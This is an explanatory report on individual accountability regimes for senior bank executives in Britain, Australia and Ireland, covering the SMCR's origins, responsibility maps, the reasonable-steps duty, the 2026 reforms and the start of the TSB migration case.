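# Individual Accountability Regimes for Senior Bank Executives, and Whether They Could Apply to AI Companies

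## Why regulators began to name responsible bank executives

An accountability regime is a law that makes named executives of a regulated firm answerable to a regulator for defined parts of its business. A bank under such a law must record which executive is responsible for each area, such as lending, computer systems or complaints. If something goes badly wrong in one of those areas, the regulator asks what that executive did to prevent it. An executive who failed to take reasonable steps (roughly, what a competent person in the same post would have done) can face a fine, a cut in pay or a ban from senior posts.

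Britain, Australia and Ireland all have regimes of this kind. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Regulators designate certain posts as "senior manager" roles and must approve each person who holds one, and the bank must file a statement of that person's responsibilities. Australia began with the Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR), which took effect for the largest banks in July 2018. After the Hayne Royal Commission, a public inquiry into financial misconduct, Parliament replaced it with the Financial Accountability Regime (FAR), which has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension trustees since March 2025.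 Ireland's Individual Accountability Framework (IAF) followed a scandal in which lenders denied customers the cheap "tracker" mortgage rates they were owed. The first parts of the framework took effect in December 2023, and its core, the Senior Executive Accountability Regime (SEAR), has applied to banks and other large firms since July 2024.

Two kinds of regulator enforce these laws. A prudential regulator checks whether a bank has the capital, cash and controls to survive. A conduct regulator checks whether it treats customers fairly and behaves honestly in markets. A bank can satisfy one regulator but not the other, since selling people insurance they can't use may be very profitable for years. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, is the prudential regulator, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is the conduct regulator. Australia also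 has two bodies, while the Central Bank of Ireland does both jobs.

The difference affects how many people a regulator wants to cover. In their joint consultation on the British regime, *Strengthening accountability in banking* (2014), the FCA and PRA reasoned that more people can harm a bank's customers than can harm the bank. Below the level of senior managers, the PRA therefore wanted yearly fitness checks only on staff who take material risks. The FCA also wanted them on financial advisers and staff who submit benchmark rates, and it proposed conduct rules for nearly everyone except staff such as caterers and security guards.

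### Fines for the firm, ignorance at the top

The standard diagnosis of what went wrong in British banking is the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013). Parliament had set up the Commission, a cross-party committee of both Houses chaired by the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie, in 2012. By then the bank rescues had cost British taxpayers a cash outlay that peaked at £133 billion, more than £2,000 for every person in the country. Banks had also sold payment protection insurance (PPI), meant to cover loan repayments if the borrower lost an income, to large numbers of people who did not need it or could never claim on it. Traders at several banks had rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that was calculated from banks' reported borrowing costs and used to price trillions of dollars of loans.

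In January 2013 the Commission questioned four former executives of the Swiss bank UBS, a month after regulators had fined UBS $1.5 billion for rigging LIBOR. Each had run the investment bank during part of the rigging. All four said they first heard of it from the press in 2011, according to Fox Business' *Ex UBS bosses accused of "staggering" ignorance*. UBS staff had boasted about the rigging in emails and chat rooms, and five internal audits had missed it. Marcel Rohner, chief executive from 2007 to 2009, said he had been fighting for the bank's survival and denied negligence. Jerker Johansson, who headed the investment bank for just over a year, conceded that management had been negligent.

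All four may well have told the truth about what they knew. If a regulator can punish executives only by proving that they took part in misconduct or knew of it, honest ignorance is a complete defence, and executives are safer the less they ask. Andrew Bailey, who ran the PRA when the SMCR began, said in *Culture in financial services* (2016) that the old rules had in practice dealt with culpability rather than responsibility. Executives are responsible for everything in their charge, including what they never examined, but culpable only for what they did wrong.

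The other common defence was that a committee had made the decision. Big banks do make most major decisions in committee, and a board is badly placed to work out who contributed what. The legal scholars Tim Bowley and Steve Kourabas, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Australia’s Financial Accountability Regime Aims to Strengthen Corporate Accountability*, point out that directors of large companies are mostly part-time and know less than the managers they oversee, while real authority is spread among many managers below the board. They call the result an "accountability gap".

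### What the Commission found in the Approved Persons Regime

Britain already regulated individual bankers through the Approved Persons Regime. Anyone taking up a designated post needed the regulator's approval first, and then had to follow a set of principles or risk sanction. The Commission called the regime a "complex and confused mess".

The Commission's main complaint was that the regime did little beyond vetting people before they took up their posts. Neither the regulator (until 2013 the Financial Services Authority, or FSA) nor the bank had to define what an approved person would then be responsible for. The vetting was also unreliable. In a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013), Lord Turnbull, a member of the Commission, cited the Reverend Paul Flowers, who was approved as chairman of the Co-operative Bank with very little experience of banking.

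The regime also classed many people as having "significant influence" who were not really senior decision-makers. It did not cover many of the people involved in rigging LIBOR, who had never needed approval, so regulators could not take effective enforcement action against them.

The FSA could already impose very large fines and bar a person from the industry for life, and the Commission heard no case for adding to these civil sanctions. But regulators rarely used them against senior people. Turnbull told the House of Lords in October 2013 that, by his own research, the whole crisis had led to one person being fined and one negotiated agreement (Parallel Parliament, *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill Debate*, 2013). The Commission attributed this to an "accountability firewall" of collective responsibility. Investigators could not tell from a bank's structure who had been in charge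 of what failed, so they had nobody to fine.

The Commission also blamed the regulators. By their own description, they investigated from the bottom up, and in a large bank such investigations tend to stall a few levels below the top. The FSA had first raised the idea of reforming the regime in January 2010, agreed changes that September, and then went back to redesign them.

### What it proposed instead

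The Commission wanted to replace the regime for banks with a new Senior Persons Regime. It argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", so a bank would have to assign every key activity and risk to a specific senior individual, who would formally accept responsibility for it. Committees could still make decisions and executives could still delegate, but that individual would remain responsible.

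Several details dealt with ways a bank might get round this. The assignments had to reflect who actually held power. People could share a responsibility only where it came with the office, as with ordinary board membership. A Senior Person could not report to anyone in the British organisation who was not also a Senior Person, so a bank could not name a subordinate instead of the real boss. Anyone leaving a post had to write a handover certificate describing how they had exercised their responsibilities and what problems their successor should know about, which would later help an investigator work out who was in charge when a failure began.

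Below this level, a Licensing Regime would cover all staff who could seriously harm the bank or its customers. The bank, not the regulator, would vet them, and they would all have to follow a single set of conduct rules.

Two further proposals from the Commission were more contentious. The first reversed the usual burden of proof. Once a regulator had won a case against a bank, any Senior Person whose assigned responsibilities bore directly on the failure would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps. Parliament enacted a version of this but dropped it before it took effect. The second was a criminal offence of reckless misconduct in managing a bank. The Commission expected convictions to be hard to get, but thought the possibility of prison would still "give pause for thought".

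The Commission rejected both milder and blunter proposals. Bankers had suggested a professional body like those in medicine or law. The Commission thought this might take a generation, because banking has no large common core of learning and the body's powers would conflict with the regulators'. The government had suggested a presumption that directors of a failed bank should not hold such a post again. The Commission objected that this would deter people from joining the board of a struggling bank and tempt powerful people to avoid the title of director. The presumption would probably not have applied to most of the recent scandals, including LIBOR and PPI.

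Parliament put the central recommendations into the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, under new names. Senior Persons became senior managers, and licensing became certification.

### Why a fine on the firm is not enough

The economic argument is that fining a bank can cost the responsible executive very little. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an executive can earn a £300,000 bonus by pushing a product that carries a one-in-four chance of a £200 million fine. The bank's expected loss is £50 million, but if she owns one hundred-thousandth of its shares, her part of that loss is £500. The fine may also arrive six years later, when she has sold the shares and works somewhere else. The loss then falls on the current shareholders, some of whom bought their shares after the misconduct ended.

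A bigger fine does not obviously fix this. It raises her £500 to £1,000.

The Commission wanted part of every fine to fall on shareholders, for roughly the reason an economist might give, that big enough fines would make them write pay contracts that punish misconduct. But it doubted that they would do much. Shareholders can lose no more than their stake while their possible gain has no limit, even the largest investors hold only small stakes in any one bank, and before the crisis some shareholders had criticised banks for being too cautious. So the Commission also wanted regulators to recover much of each fine from the deferred bonuses of staff who were at the bank at the time of the misconduct, with the heaviest cuts for those directly involved and their supervisors. It had found past fines "pitiful" beside the profits of the misconduct, and warned against letting firms treat them as a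 business cost.

In *Strengthening Governance Frameworks to Mitigate Misconduct Risk* (2018), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, cited an estimate that global banks had incurred more than $320 billion in fines and legal costs since the financial crisis. It noted that the fines had generally fallen on firms rather than individuals. Its chair, Mark Carney, argued that the money paid in fines could have supported up to $5 trillion of lending if banks had kept it as capital. That figure is an upper limit and assumes that banks would not have paid the money out as dividends. His narrower argument, that it is inefficient to rely only on penalising institutions and their shareholders after misconduct has occurred, does not depend on the figure. Legal scholars have also been sceptical of corporate fines. Hickman (2022), for example, doubts in *Is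 the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* that they work either as a remedy or as an incentive to improve.

These arguments are based on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements of what bankers do. They support penalising individuals as well as firms. No executive can pay £200 million, and the Commission thought action against a person would usually follow a successful action against the bank, because the first action establishes what went wrong.

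### Naming people and examining behaviour

Naming executives was one of two responses to the crisis. The other was the culture review, in which a supervisor uses interviews, surveys and observation to examine how people in a firm behave and make decisions. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, started these reviews in 2010 because it thought failed banks had often had adequate governance structures but poor behaviour inside them. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, its 2015 handbook for other supervisors, reports on more than 50 assessments of banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices. The assessments looked mainly at management boards, examining how members reach decisions, how they communicate and whether anyone contradicts the chief executive. The central bank's staff judged that more than half of the boards had serious problems.

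The Financial Stability Board put both responses in its 2018 toolkit and left regulators to choose or combine them.

| | Naming executives | Reviewing culture |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who answered for this area, and did that person take reasonable steps? | How do people here decide things, and what keeps them from objecting? |
| Typical evidence | Responsibility documents, minutes, the reports an executive received | Interviews, staff surveys, observation of meetings |
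| Whom it addresses | One person, by name | Usually the board or management team as a group |
| What can follow | A fine, a pay cut, a ban | A confidential report and a demand for a plan |

At a hypothetical bank, the head of retail sets a target that six in ten new loans be sold with repayment insurance. Branch staff who miss it lose their bonus. Within a year, staff are selling the policy to self-employed borrowers, who cannot claim under its terms.

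When responsibilities are assigned to named executives, a supervisor starts with the record of who answers for retail sales, which lists the head of retail. The supervisor then asks what she saw and when. If the monthly figures showed a jump in rejected claims in March and she did nothing until a newspaper called in November, the supervisor has a case against her. There is probably no case if she ordered a check on eligibility in April and the branches falsified it.

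A culture reviewer could begin work before any customer had complained. He would ask branch staff what happens to colleagues who miss the target, and sit in on the executive committee to see whether anyone questions it. He might learn that the head of compliance once questioned the target, that the chief executive cut him off, and that nobody has raised it since. His report to the board would cover how the board runs its meetings as much as insurance.

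"We cannot write a regulatory rule that settles culture", Bailey said in a 2016 speech, though he also said that every major failure he knew of at a bank was caused partly by a failure of culture. He hoped that personal responsibility would be the "hook" that led firms to change their own culture. In the invented bank, that depends on whether being named as responsible for the target leads the head of retail to ask the compliance head what he had been trying to say.

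## How the UK regime assigns responsibilities to named managers

UK regulators define the categories of responsibility and approve the most senior managers. The bank writes nearly everything else, including the two documents a supervisor is likely to read first: the statement of responsibilities for each senior manager and the map showing how responsibilities are divided across the bank.

### Dividing up the bank

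The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) designate certain posts as senior management functions (SMFs) and number them. SMF1 is the chief executive, SMF2 the head of finance and SMF24 the head of operations and technology. The list also includes some non-executives, such as the chairs of the board and of its audit, risk and pay committees. Some duties are attached to particular functions. The holder of SMF2, for instance, manages the firm's financial resources and reports on them to the board, as the PRA explained in its 2020 evaluation.

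Other duties do not belong naturally to any one job, and the regulators list these separately as prescribed responsibilities. They include whistleblowing, outsourcing, the firm's culture and the regime's own certification of staff below the senior managers. The bank must give each prescribed responsibility to a senior manager of its choice. The main test is whether that person is the most senior one managing the area, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026). The FCA's new guidance also lists the posts most likely to suit each responsibility and those that a firm would find harder to justify.

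The list of functions still leaves gaps. If nobody who holds a listed function runs the bank's marketing, for example, the person who does may need approval as SMF18. The *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* by the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars defines SMF18 as overall responsibility for an area that no other approved senior manager covers. The FCA expects an SMF18 to be the most senior person reporting to the board on that area. It dropped a statement that the holder should have "equal status" with the executive directors after firms with complicated group structures objected.

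Shared duties are a weak point in the regime. If one manager is responsible for outsourced software and another for outsourced call centres, each can plausibly argue that a failed contract covering both was the other's responsibility. The FCA therefore lets two senior managers split a prescribed responsibility only in limited circumstances, on which it issued further guidance in April 2026, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

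### The statement and the map

The bank sends each senior manager's statement of responsibilities to the regulator with the application for approval. The bank also draws up a single responsibilities map that covers its reporting lines, its governance and how the individual statements fit together.

The responsibilities map and the statements of responsibilities can become inconsistent if a bank reorganises and updates the map but leaves a manager's statement describing last year's job. Both documents must be comprehensive and up to date "at all times". One respondent asked the PRA to delete those words, but the PRA refused in its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). In 2020, it had recommended reminding the senior managers in charge of the regime inside each firm that they were responsible for the quality of the statements.

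Until April 2026, a bank had to send the regulators updates as changes occurred. It now has up to six months, and if it revises a manager's statement of responsibilities several times in that period, it only has to send the latest version. Some respondents told the FCA that this could lead to missed deadlines and to statements that no longer match the bank's responsibilities map. The bank must still keep the earlier versions, but an investigator who needs to know who ran a business at a particular time may have to get them from the bank under investigation.

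### Vetting the people

The bank assesses a candidate for a senior manager's post before the regulator does. It must be satisfied that the person is fit and proper, which covers honesty, competence and financial soundness. It also collects references and a criminal record check. Since April 2026 that check can be up to six months old, up from three, and a senior manager who moves to another senior post in the same group does not need a new one.

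The regulator then has three months to decide. In its latest quarterly figures, the FCA met that limit for 99.7% of applications and decided 94.7% within two months, which the government wants to make the new limit. The PRA cut its median time from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later.

These figures only measure speed. The number of refusals is also little guide to how strict the vetting is. The Prudential Regulation Authority stated in 2020 that it had issued no formal rejections, but firms may withdraw an application before it is rejected. Judging how strict the vetting is would require knowing how many candidates withdrew and why.

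Regulators can also approve someone for a limited time or with conditions, but they have done this much less often than they and Parliament envisaged. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) attributes this to the stigma of the formal warning and decision notices that a regulator has to issue when it imposes a condition. The Treasury plans to let firms request the condition or time limit themselves, with no notices if the regulator agrees.

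Below the senior managers, the bank itself must certify every year that staff whose jobs could cause serious harm are fit and proper. About 139,000 people across the financial sector hold such jobs, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The PRA prescribes no procedure, but the bank must record that it is satisfied with the person and state what work the certificate covers. The FCA accepts an email as the certificate and lets firms assess staff during the annual appraisal. A bank that must issue thousands of certificates has an incentive to treat them as routine, and several respondents told the Treasury that the certificate had become a formality.

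The conduct rules require staff to act with integrity and due skill, to be open with the regulators and to treat customers fairly. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, keep it within the rules and delegate properly, and must disclose any information the regulators would reasonably expect to receive. A bank that formally disciplines someone for a breach must report it to the regulators. The PRA found in 2020 that firms used these reports only to a limited extent. Respondents to the Treasury's consultation complained that they did not know what the regulators did with the reports.

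Finally, references are supposed to stop people with a record of misconduct from hiding it when they move to another bank. The hiring firm must take reasonable steps to obtain references covering the previous six years. According to *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, by the law firm Kingsley Napley, the former employer must disclose breaches of the conduct rules and related disciplinary action, even if it signed a settlement with the employee about what the reference would contain.

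This works less well for an employee who resigns halfway through an investigation, because the bank then suspects misconduct but has made no finding. The regulators' April 2026 guidance tells firms to consider disclosing the suspected misconduct if they have reasonable grounds to believe it happened. Two respondents told the PRA that disclosure might breach employment law. The PRA replied that firms must weigh their legal duties case by case, so a cautious employer can still leave the matter out.

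### Following a product to a person

Suppose a retail bank sells a £15-a-month current account that comes with travel insurance. The cover stops at age 70, but the branches have sold the account to 9,000 people older than that. In November 2027 a supervisor at the FCA notices complaints about the account.

She starts with the map, which shows that the head of retail runs the branches and designs the accounts, the chief operating officer handles complaints, and the head of compliance monitors sales. She then reads their statements. The head of retail's statement covers the design and sale of personal accounts, so he answers for selling this account to people who could not use the insurance. She also asks the chief operating officer whether anyone passed the complaints on.

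Then she checks the dates. The branch software blocked sales to anyone over 70 until somebody switched off the block in February. The head of retail only arrived in June. His predecessor had gone on sick leave in January, and a deputy had been running the division.

The bank was entitled to do this under the 12-week rule, which lets someone without approval cover a senior manager's post if the vacancy is temporary or reasonably unforeseen. Until April 2026 a bank had to apply for approval and receive it within the 12 weeks. Now it only has to apply within 12 weeks, and the stand-in can carry on until the regulator decides. The regulator has up to three months to decide, so an unapproved person could run the division for almost half a year. Some firms wanted 24 to 26 weeks to apply, but the PRA refused, saying firms would come to treat long gaps as normal and neglect succession planning.

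So the supervisor should ask the deputy about February. The regulators closed one loophole in April 2026, when they applied the senior managers' conduct rules to stand-ins. The bank still cannot give a stand-in any prescribed responsibilities, so the supervisor also has to find out who held the absent manager's responsibilities. The deputy can point out that he had been in the job for a month, and the PRA considers time in the job when it judges whether someone took reasonable steps.

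Now suppose he shows her an email from Toronto in which the parent company's head of consumer banking told every subsidiary to remove age limits from account sales. That executive has never worked for the British bank, but she may still count as one of its senior managers, under the function for group executives (SMF7), if she has significant influence over how it runs its regulated business.

Whether she does is a matter of judgment, and the PRA had trouble drawing the line. Its draft guidance gave the example of group executives who set strategy in areas key to the British firm. Several respondents objected that this contradicted the PRA's existing focus on people who implement the group's strategy in Britain. The final version covers those who implement the strategy or can otherwise affect the safety and soundness of the British business. An executive who orders the British branches to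 switch off the block is probably covered, while one who writes a worldwide policy and leaves each country to apply it probably isn't.

The bank first judges whether someone at head office needs a British regulator's approval, and it may be reluctant to tell head office that someone does. The PRA can identify such a person itself, but expects to do so only in exceptional circumstances. Five respondents objected even to that, mostly because they thought it made Britain less competitive. If the bank never put forward the executive in Toronto and nobody challenged the omission, the supervisor will find no statement of responsibilities for her. The FCA's version of the guidance, which covers firms that it alone regulates, is meant to reduce the number of group executives in the regime.

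### Asking who will fix it

Supervisors also use the statements and the map when nobody is under investigation. The Prudential Regulation Authority says that, from its perspective, the regime is led by supervision rather than enforcement. When supervisors require a bank to fix something, they can ask which named manager will see that it is done. At the invented bank, one senior manager would then be responsible for refunding the 9,000 customers by an agreed date, instead of the whole board receiving a letter. If the bank cannot name anyone, the map has left that responsibility unassigned.

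The PRA reported in 2020 that its supervisors used the regime extensively and that it gave them more influence over firms. The PRA was assessing its own tool, partly by surveying its own supervisors. Still, a supervisor has less to prove when asking which manager is responsible than when seeking a fine, so the regime could plausibly help supervisors identify responsible managers even if sanctions are rare.

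Supervisors also use named responsibility to address new risks. For example, the PRA has published guidance on senior managers' responsibilities for algorithmic trading and crypto assets. Each such addition comes close to creating a prescribed responsibility outside the official list. The 2020 evaluation advised supervisors to use the existing responsibilities wherever possible, but a respondent to the 2025 consultation still asked the PRA to stop creating "quasi-PRs", meaning unofficial prescribed responsibilities.

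### The plan to halve the burden

In July 2025 the government and the two regulators opened consultations on cutting the regime back, with a shared target of halving its burden on firms. The first phase consists of the rule changes of April 2026 and a few more that followed in July. The regulators could make these changes without new legislation, and most are modest. For example, the FCA estimated that removing overlapping certifications would cut the number of certified roles by about 15%.

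Bigger changes require new legislation, and HM Treasury published its plan for that legislation on 22 April 2026. On 22 October, the regulators opened consultations on a second phase, proposing how they would use the freedom the new law would give them.

| | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff below senior managers | Firm certifies each person every year, as statute requires | No formal certificate, but firms must still check competence and conduct |
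| Appointing a senior manager | Regulator approves the person first, except for interim cover | For some posts, firm vets the person and notifies the regulator |
| Time limit for the regulator's decision | Three months | Two months |
| Statements of responsibilities | Statute prescribes how firms provide and update them | Regulators decide in their own rules |
| Reports of conduct breaches | Firm reports breaches that led to formal disciplinary action | For most staff, only final written warnings and dismissals, up to 14 months later |

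The Treasury had also planned to let the regulators designate fewer posts as senior management functions, but it then took legal advice and found that they already had the power to do so.

The Treasury received 58 responses, and a significant majority wanted certification removed from the statute. Large firms said they carried out thousands of individual assessments a year, which took up the time of personnel staff, compliance staff and line managers, with no clear evidence that customers were safer. A small minority said that certification makes people below the senior managers feel accountable, and that without a statutory duty standards would vary, particularly at smaller firms. Some supporters of removal worried that the regulators would replace certification with something equally onerous.

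Supporters of replacing approval with notification argued that banks could promote people and plan successions faster. Opponents thought a bank would judge its own candidate less objectively than a regulator would, and might appoint someone unsuitable under pressure from group headquarters. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* gave a similar warning after the October proposals.

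Most of the respondents were financial firms or their trade associations, and they bear the cost of the regime. Their agreement is good evidence that certification is tedious and expensive, but much weaker evidence that it achieves nothing. The objection about group headquarters also seems serious, because a subsidiary would struggle to refuse a bad candidate its parent insists on, and at present it can leave the refusal to the regulator. The Treasury partly answers this by proposing that regulators be able to require particular firms to get approval before filling posts that normally need only a notification.

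The FCA estimates that the changes will save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what they now spend on complying with the regime, according to EconoTimes. That implies a current cost of roughly £430 million a year. The FCA also estimates a net benefit of £1.91 billion over ten years, after £61.7 million in transition costs. Ten annual savings of £229.9 million, discounted at the Treasury's usual 3.5% a year, are worth between £1.9 billion and £2 billion, depending on when they start. So the net benefit estimate seems to allow little or nothing for the cost of any extra misconduct. Yet the FCA acknowledges that the changes could raise risk by leaving regulators with less information and fewer preventive tools. It relies on firms' continuing duties and the accountability of senior managers to contain that risk.

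The reforms would cut back the vetting of senior managers but leave that accountability largely unchanged. A manager whom the bank had only notified to the regulator would have the same duties as one the regulator had approved. The old Approved Persons Regime, by contrast, required vetting but did not define managers' responsibilities.

The necessary changes to the law are in the Financial Services and Markets Bill, as the law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* confirms. The bill began in the House of Lords, reached the Commons in September 2026 and was still there on 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The second-phase consultations close on 22 January 2027. If Parliament passes the bill, the FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and bring them into force in the second. The Lloyd's Market Association, which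 represents underwriters in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, wants a faster timetable, according to Recamara (2026), in *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*. Until the new rules start, firms must keep certifying their staff every year.

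## The duty to take reasonable steps

A regulator that knows which executive was in charge of the area where a failure happened still has to show what that executive did wrong. British law allows it to act if the executive broke a conduct rule, was knowingly concerned in the firm's breach, or breached the duty of responsibility, which applies only to senior managers.

The duty is in section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, in *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities*. To use it, the FCA must prove four things:

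1. The person was a senior manager of the firm.
2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement at that time.
3. The person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

Section 66B sets the conditions for action by the PRA.

The duty of responsibility closely resembles Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. But Rule 2's wording allows a regulator to enforce it without proving that the firm broke any requirement. Under the duty of responsibility, the regulator must prove that the firm did, and the manager can dispute the breach even if the bank has already admitted it. According to the FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding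 whether to take action*, part of its handbook, findings from proceedings that a manager took no part in do not bind that manager. If a bank settles quickly to put a scandal behind it, the FCA may still have to prove the same breach in its case against the manager.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Parliament's first version of the duty, passed in 2013, reversed the burden of proof, as the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had proposed. The first three elements were the same, but that version of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* would have required the manager to disprove the fourth by satisfying the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps.

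The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin or evenly balanced. Suppose a manager says that she phoned the head of compliance in March about a rise in complaints, and he cannot remember whether she did. Under the 2013 wording, she would lose unless she could show that she probably made the call, whereas under the present law the regulator has to show that she probably did not.

The Treasury dropped the reversal on 15 October 2015, less than five months before the regime began. The government, the PRA and the FCA had all supported it (Venkata, *A change of heart*, 2016). The Treasury proposed the present duty instead, and wanted it to apply in the same form to senior managers across the financial industry (CMS Law-Now, *Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, 2015).

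At first, ministers relied heavily on that wider scope, arguing that a reversed burden would be too harsh on small firms such as credit unions, whose boards are often made up of unpaid volunteers. But this was only a reason to exempt small firms, which Labour offered to do in the Lords debate of 15 December 2015 (Parallel Parliament, 2015). Lord Turnbull, who supported the government, conceded that the minister had put too much weight on the argument.

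Lord Sharkey, a Liberal Democrat, made a stronger case for keeping the reversal. He argued that regulators had always known who ran the departments that failed but lacked evidence of what those people knew, and that a list of responsibilities would not supply it. Tracey McDermott, the regulator's head of enforcement, had told the Commission in 2013 that the standard of evidence was the main obstacle to penalising senior executives. Sharkey added that banks could easily outspend the FCA on lawyers.

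McDermott's evidence also gave the government some support. Lord McFall, a member of the Commission who wanted to keep the reversal, recalled her saying that the UBS investigation had failed because there was no adequate chart of who was in charge, according to Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill Debate* (2015). The statements of responsibilities were meant to solve that problem.

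Several lawyers in the Lords objected on principle to reversing the burden of proof. Lord Brown, a retired judge, said that a manager would be found guilty in a case of doubt. He accepted that the law sometimes reverses the burden, and had sat on a 2008 case that upheld the reversal for employers' duties on workplace safety. But he thought a finding of misconduct against a banker was too serious to allow it. He also expected the courts to soften the provision by requiring the manager only to produce some evidence, leaving it with very little effect.

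The PRA had changed its mind too. Turnbull reported that Andrew Bailey, its chief executive, would rather change managers' behaviour than provoke "heavily lawyered responses". Turnbull had signed the Commission's recommendation but now preferred the government's version. He cited the barrister Andrew Green's review of why only one person at the failed bank HBOS had faced enforcement action. Regulators had struggled to establish personal liability, but Green did not suggest that reversing the burden of proof would have solved this.

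Lord Garel-Jones said he had been advised that many foreign bankers would refuse to work in London if the reversal of the burden of proof remained, but he gave no evidence. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, had a good reply to the related claim that the regime would be tougher without the reversal. She said that if this were true, bankers would be phoning to ask her to keep it, and none had.

Lord Pannick, a barrister, gave the best answer to Sharkey. He argued that if a manager has no record of a check she ought to have made, the regulator can use the gap as evidence against her. This works when the missing document is the manager's own work, but less well when it is a warning somebody sent her, because without it the regulator may be unable to show that she had any reason to act. Reversing the burden of proof would help the regulator in that case, but an honest manager would then have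 to prove that she never received a warning, which is also difficult.

The government's version became law, and the duty took effect on 10 May 2016, two months after the rest of the regime.

### What regulators weigh

The FCA has to establish what a manager was responsible for before it considers whether she took reasonable steps. It looks at her statement of responsibilities and the bank's responsibilities map, and also at how the bank worked in practice, using minutes, emails and recorded phone calls. CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015) predicted that managers would find it hard to deny written responsibilities, so cases would depend on whether they had taken reasonable steps.

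The FCA compares a senior manager's conduct with what a competent senior manager would have done at that time, in that specific position, with that role and in all the circumstances. The words "at that time" give managers some protection against hindsight. Because the comparison is with a competent manager rather than an average one, showing that managers at other banks were equally careless is probably not a complete defence.

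The FCA lists 18 further considerations, and the list is not exhaustive. Many concern knowledge. A manager has to deal with problems she knew about and those she should have known about. The FCA asks whether she sought a proper explanation of anything outside her expertise, and whether she took independent advice where needed. It also asks whether she adequately monitored highly profitable activities and the people responsible for them.

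A manager may delegate work if it is reasonable to do so. She must choose someone with the necessary skill, seniority and capacity, then supervise the work and keep an adequate understanding of it. If a committee makes a decision, she must inform herself beforehand and contribute with reasonable care. The FCA also considers how long she had been in the post and whether she received a proper handover.

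The FCA's list has no separate entry for a manager's budget or staff. A manager whose request for more testers was refused could still rely on that refusal, because the test covers all the circumstances. She would presumably have to explain what she did afterwards and why she let the project continue.

Baroness Kramer doubted in 2015 that the duty would change anything, because FCA guidance still required evidence of "personal culpability". The FCA now applies that requirement only to cases brought on other grounds. But it defines culpability to include conduct below the standard that would be reasonable in all the circumstances. That is hard to distinguish from the new test, so her doubt seems to have been largely justified.

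### Australia and Ireland

Australia's *Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023* describes reasonable steps mostly in terms of systems. They include appropriate governance and risk management, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, procedures for finding and fixing problems, and appropriate action when someone breaks the rules or may have done so. This list does not mention knowledge or time in post, but it is not exhaustive. Ireland's *Central Bank (Individual Accountability Framework) Act 2023* is closer to the British approach. Under it, what counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, including the person's role and the nature, scale and complexity of the firm.

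| | Britain | Australia | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Senior managers | Accountable persons at banks, insurers and pension trustees | Holders of senior posts at firms covered by SEAR |
| What they must take reasonable steps to prevent | A breach by the firm in their area | Harm to the firm's prudential standing or reputation, and material breaches of listed laws | A breach by the firm of financial services law in their area |
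| Direct penalties for the individual | Fine or ban | Disqualification; the firm must also cut bonuses | Fine of up to €1 million or disqualification |
| Direct penalties for the firm | Fine | Civil penalty | Fine |

The Australian duty is broader in that an accountable person must try to prevent anything likely to damage the firm's prudential standing, even if it would break no other law. Australia is also stricter when two executives share a responsibility, holding each accountable as if it were theirs alone.

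The penalties are weaker, and an accountable person cannot be fined merely for failing to take reasonable steps. An individual can face a civil penalty for helping the firm break its obligations, and an officer can commit an offence by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm obeys a regulator's direction. Otherwise, the regulator can disqualify the person, and the firm cuts their bonus.

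### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB, is the most detailed guide to how a British regulator applies the standard to an executive of a large retail bank. The PRA brought the case under Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, not the duty of responsibility.

TSB had separated from Lloyds in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computer systems. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform. It hired Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, to build and run the platform. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain before he joined TSB in October 2015.

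His responsibility was fairly clear. His statement of responsibilities covered the bank's technology and the design and management of the migration. TSB had split the prescribed responsibility for outsourcing between him and another senior manager, and his part included the relationship with SABIS. He also owned the entry in TSB's risk register warning that the migration could cause "operational instability".

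There had been signs of trouble for months. SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no contracts with them. In October 2017, the board received a report raising the concern that TSB still could not see all the risks this created. TSB had already moved a few services, including cash machines and its mobile app, and these had repeatedly run into problems. A report that Abarca helped to produce traced some of these problems to defects that testing had missed. Yet TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could manage the full migration.

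Abarca had played a key part in postponing the project from its original date of November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he and TSB had always meant to wait until the bank was ready.

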